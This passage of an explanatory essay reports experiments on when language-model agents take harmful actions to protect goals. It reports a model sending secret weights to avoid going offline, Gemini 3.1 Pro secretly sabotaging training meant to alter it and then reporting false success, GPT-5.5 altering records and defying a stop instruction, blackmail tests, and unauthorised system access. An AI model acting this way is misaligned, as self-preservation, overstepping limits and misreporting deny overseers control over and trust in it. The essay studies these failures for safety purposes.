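Experiments can partly answer whether a model that knows a norm will keep it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts in which it could protect its goal only by doing harm. The conflicts paired each of 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, with each of 18 harms, from delaying non-urgent help to leaving someone to die.

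The model seemed to know which harms were worse. When it compared them in pairs, a single scale of severity matched the direction of 98 per cent of its answers, and the order was broadly sensible. Jaipersaud and Creager built a similar scale for the importance of the goals, then used both to predict which side the model would take:

preference for doing the harm ≈ α + β_G × importance of goal − β_H × severity of harm

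This formula explained 56 per cent of the variation in held-out conflicts. Allowing for types of harm, such as deception or coercion, raised the figure only to 59 per cent. The model therefore showed little sign of treating any type as off limits. Harm worked more like a penalty than a constraint, so an important enough goal could outweigh it.

The researchers then wrote 94 of the conflicts into fictional workplace scenarios and varied how the model had to respond. In the last three rows of the table, the model worked through a simulated mailbox over several steps.

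| Setting | Did the harm | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two stated options | 38% | 62% | Not possible |
| Describe the next action | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Make one tool call | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Mailbox, messages open and harmful action pointed out | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Mailbox, messages open | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 3% | 13% | 84% |

In one scenario, the model could avoid ten minutes offline by sending secret model weights to an outside party. When given two options, it almost always chose to refuse. But it sent the weights in all ten runs where it had to describe its next action, and in all ten where it had to make a tool call.

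Some of the gap may come from the model failing to recognise the harm, although it looks like the model knows the norm and breaks it. The two-option version called the recipient "unauthorized" in the option itself. In the other versions, the model had to connect its own action with a sentence elsewhere in the scenario that said no outsider could receive the file. In a separate test without a story, the model chose an option and then acted. It did the harm in 98 per cent of runs after a harmful choice and 3 per cent after a refusal, so its actions can follow its judgment closely when the choice is explicit.

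The harm rates aren't rates of wrongdoing either, since many people would send a false message to prevent a hundred deaths. The 3 per cent in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because in most of those runs the model never reached the point of doing the harm or refusing. A more capable agent would probably find the facts more often, and we can't tell from this experiment what it would do next. The labels are also approximate, as one of the researchers agreed with the language model judge on only 25 of 30 mailbox runs.

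Lynch and colleagues tested much stronger models in simulated jobs. In one, an AI company planned to remove some of a model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the agent had already objected on welfare grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run, it replaced the numbers that specified what to remove with zeros, so the training removed nothing, and then it reported success. When the project leader questioned the agent, it said it had put its own assessment above her instructions and hidden its actions. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, although many interfered openly.

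In this case, a learned idea of harm gave the agent a reason to break the rules on deference and honesty. Something similar happened when GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was misleading investors. In some runs it helped him alter the records, and in one it warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Better knowledge of harm wouldn't settle such cases, because the agent also has to know when it may act on that knowledge.

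The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. That doesn't necessarily mean the results exaggerate the risk. In Anthropic's earlier *Agentic misalignment* experiments, which included blackmail tests, a model misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but Anthropic (2026) also describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.
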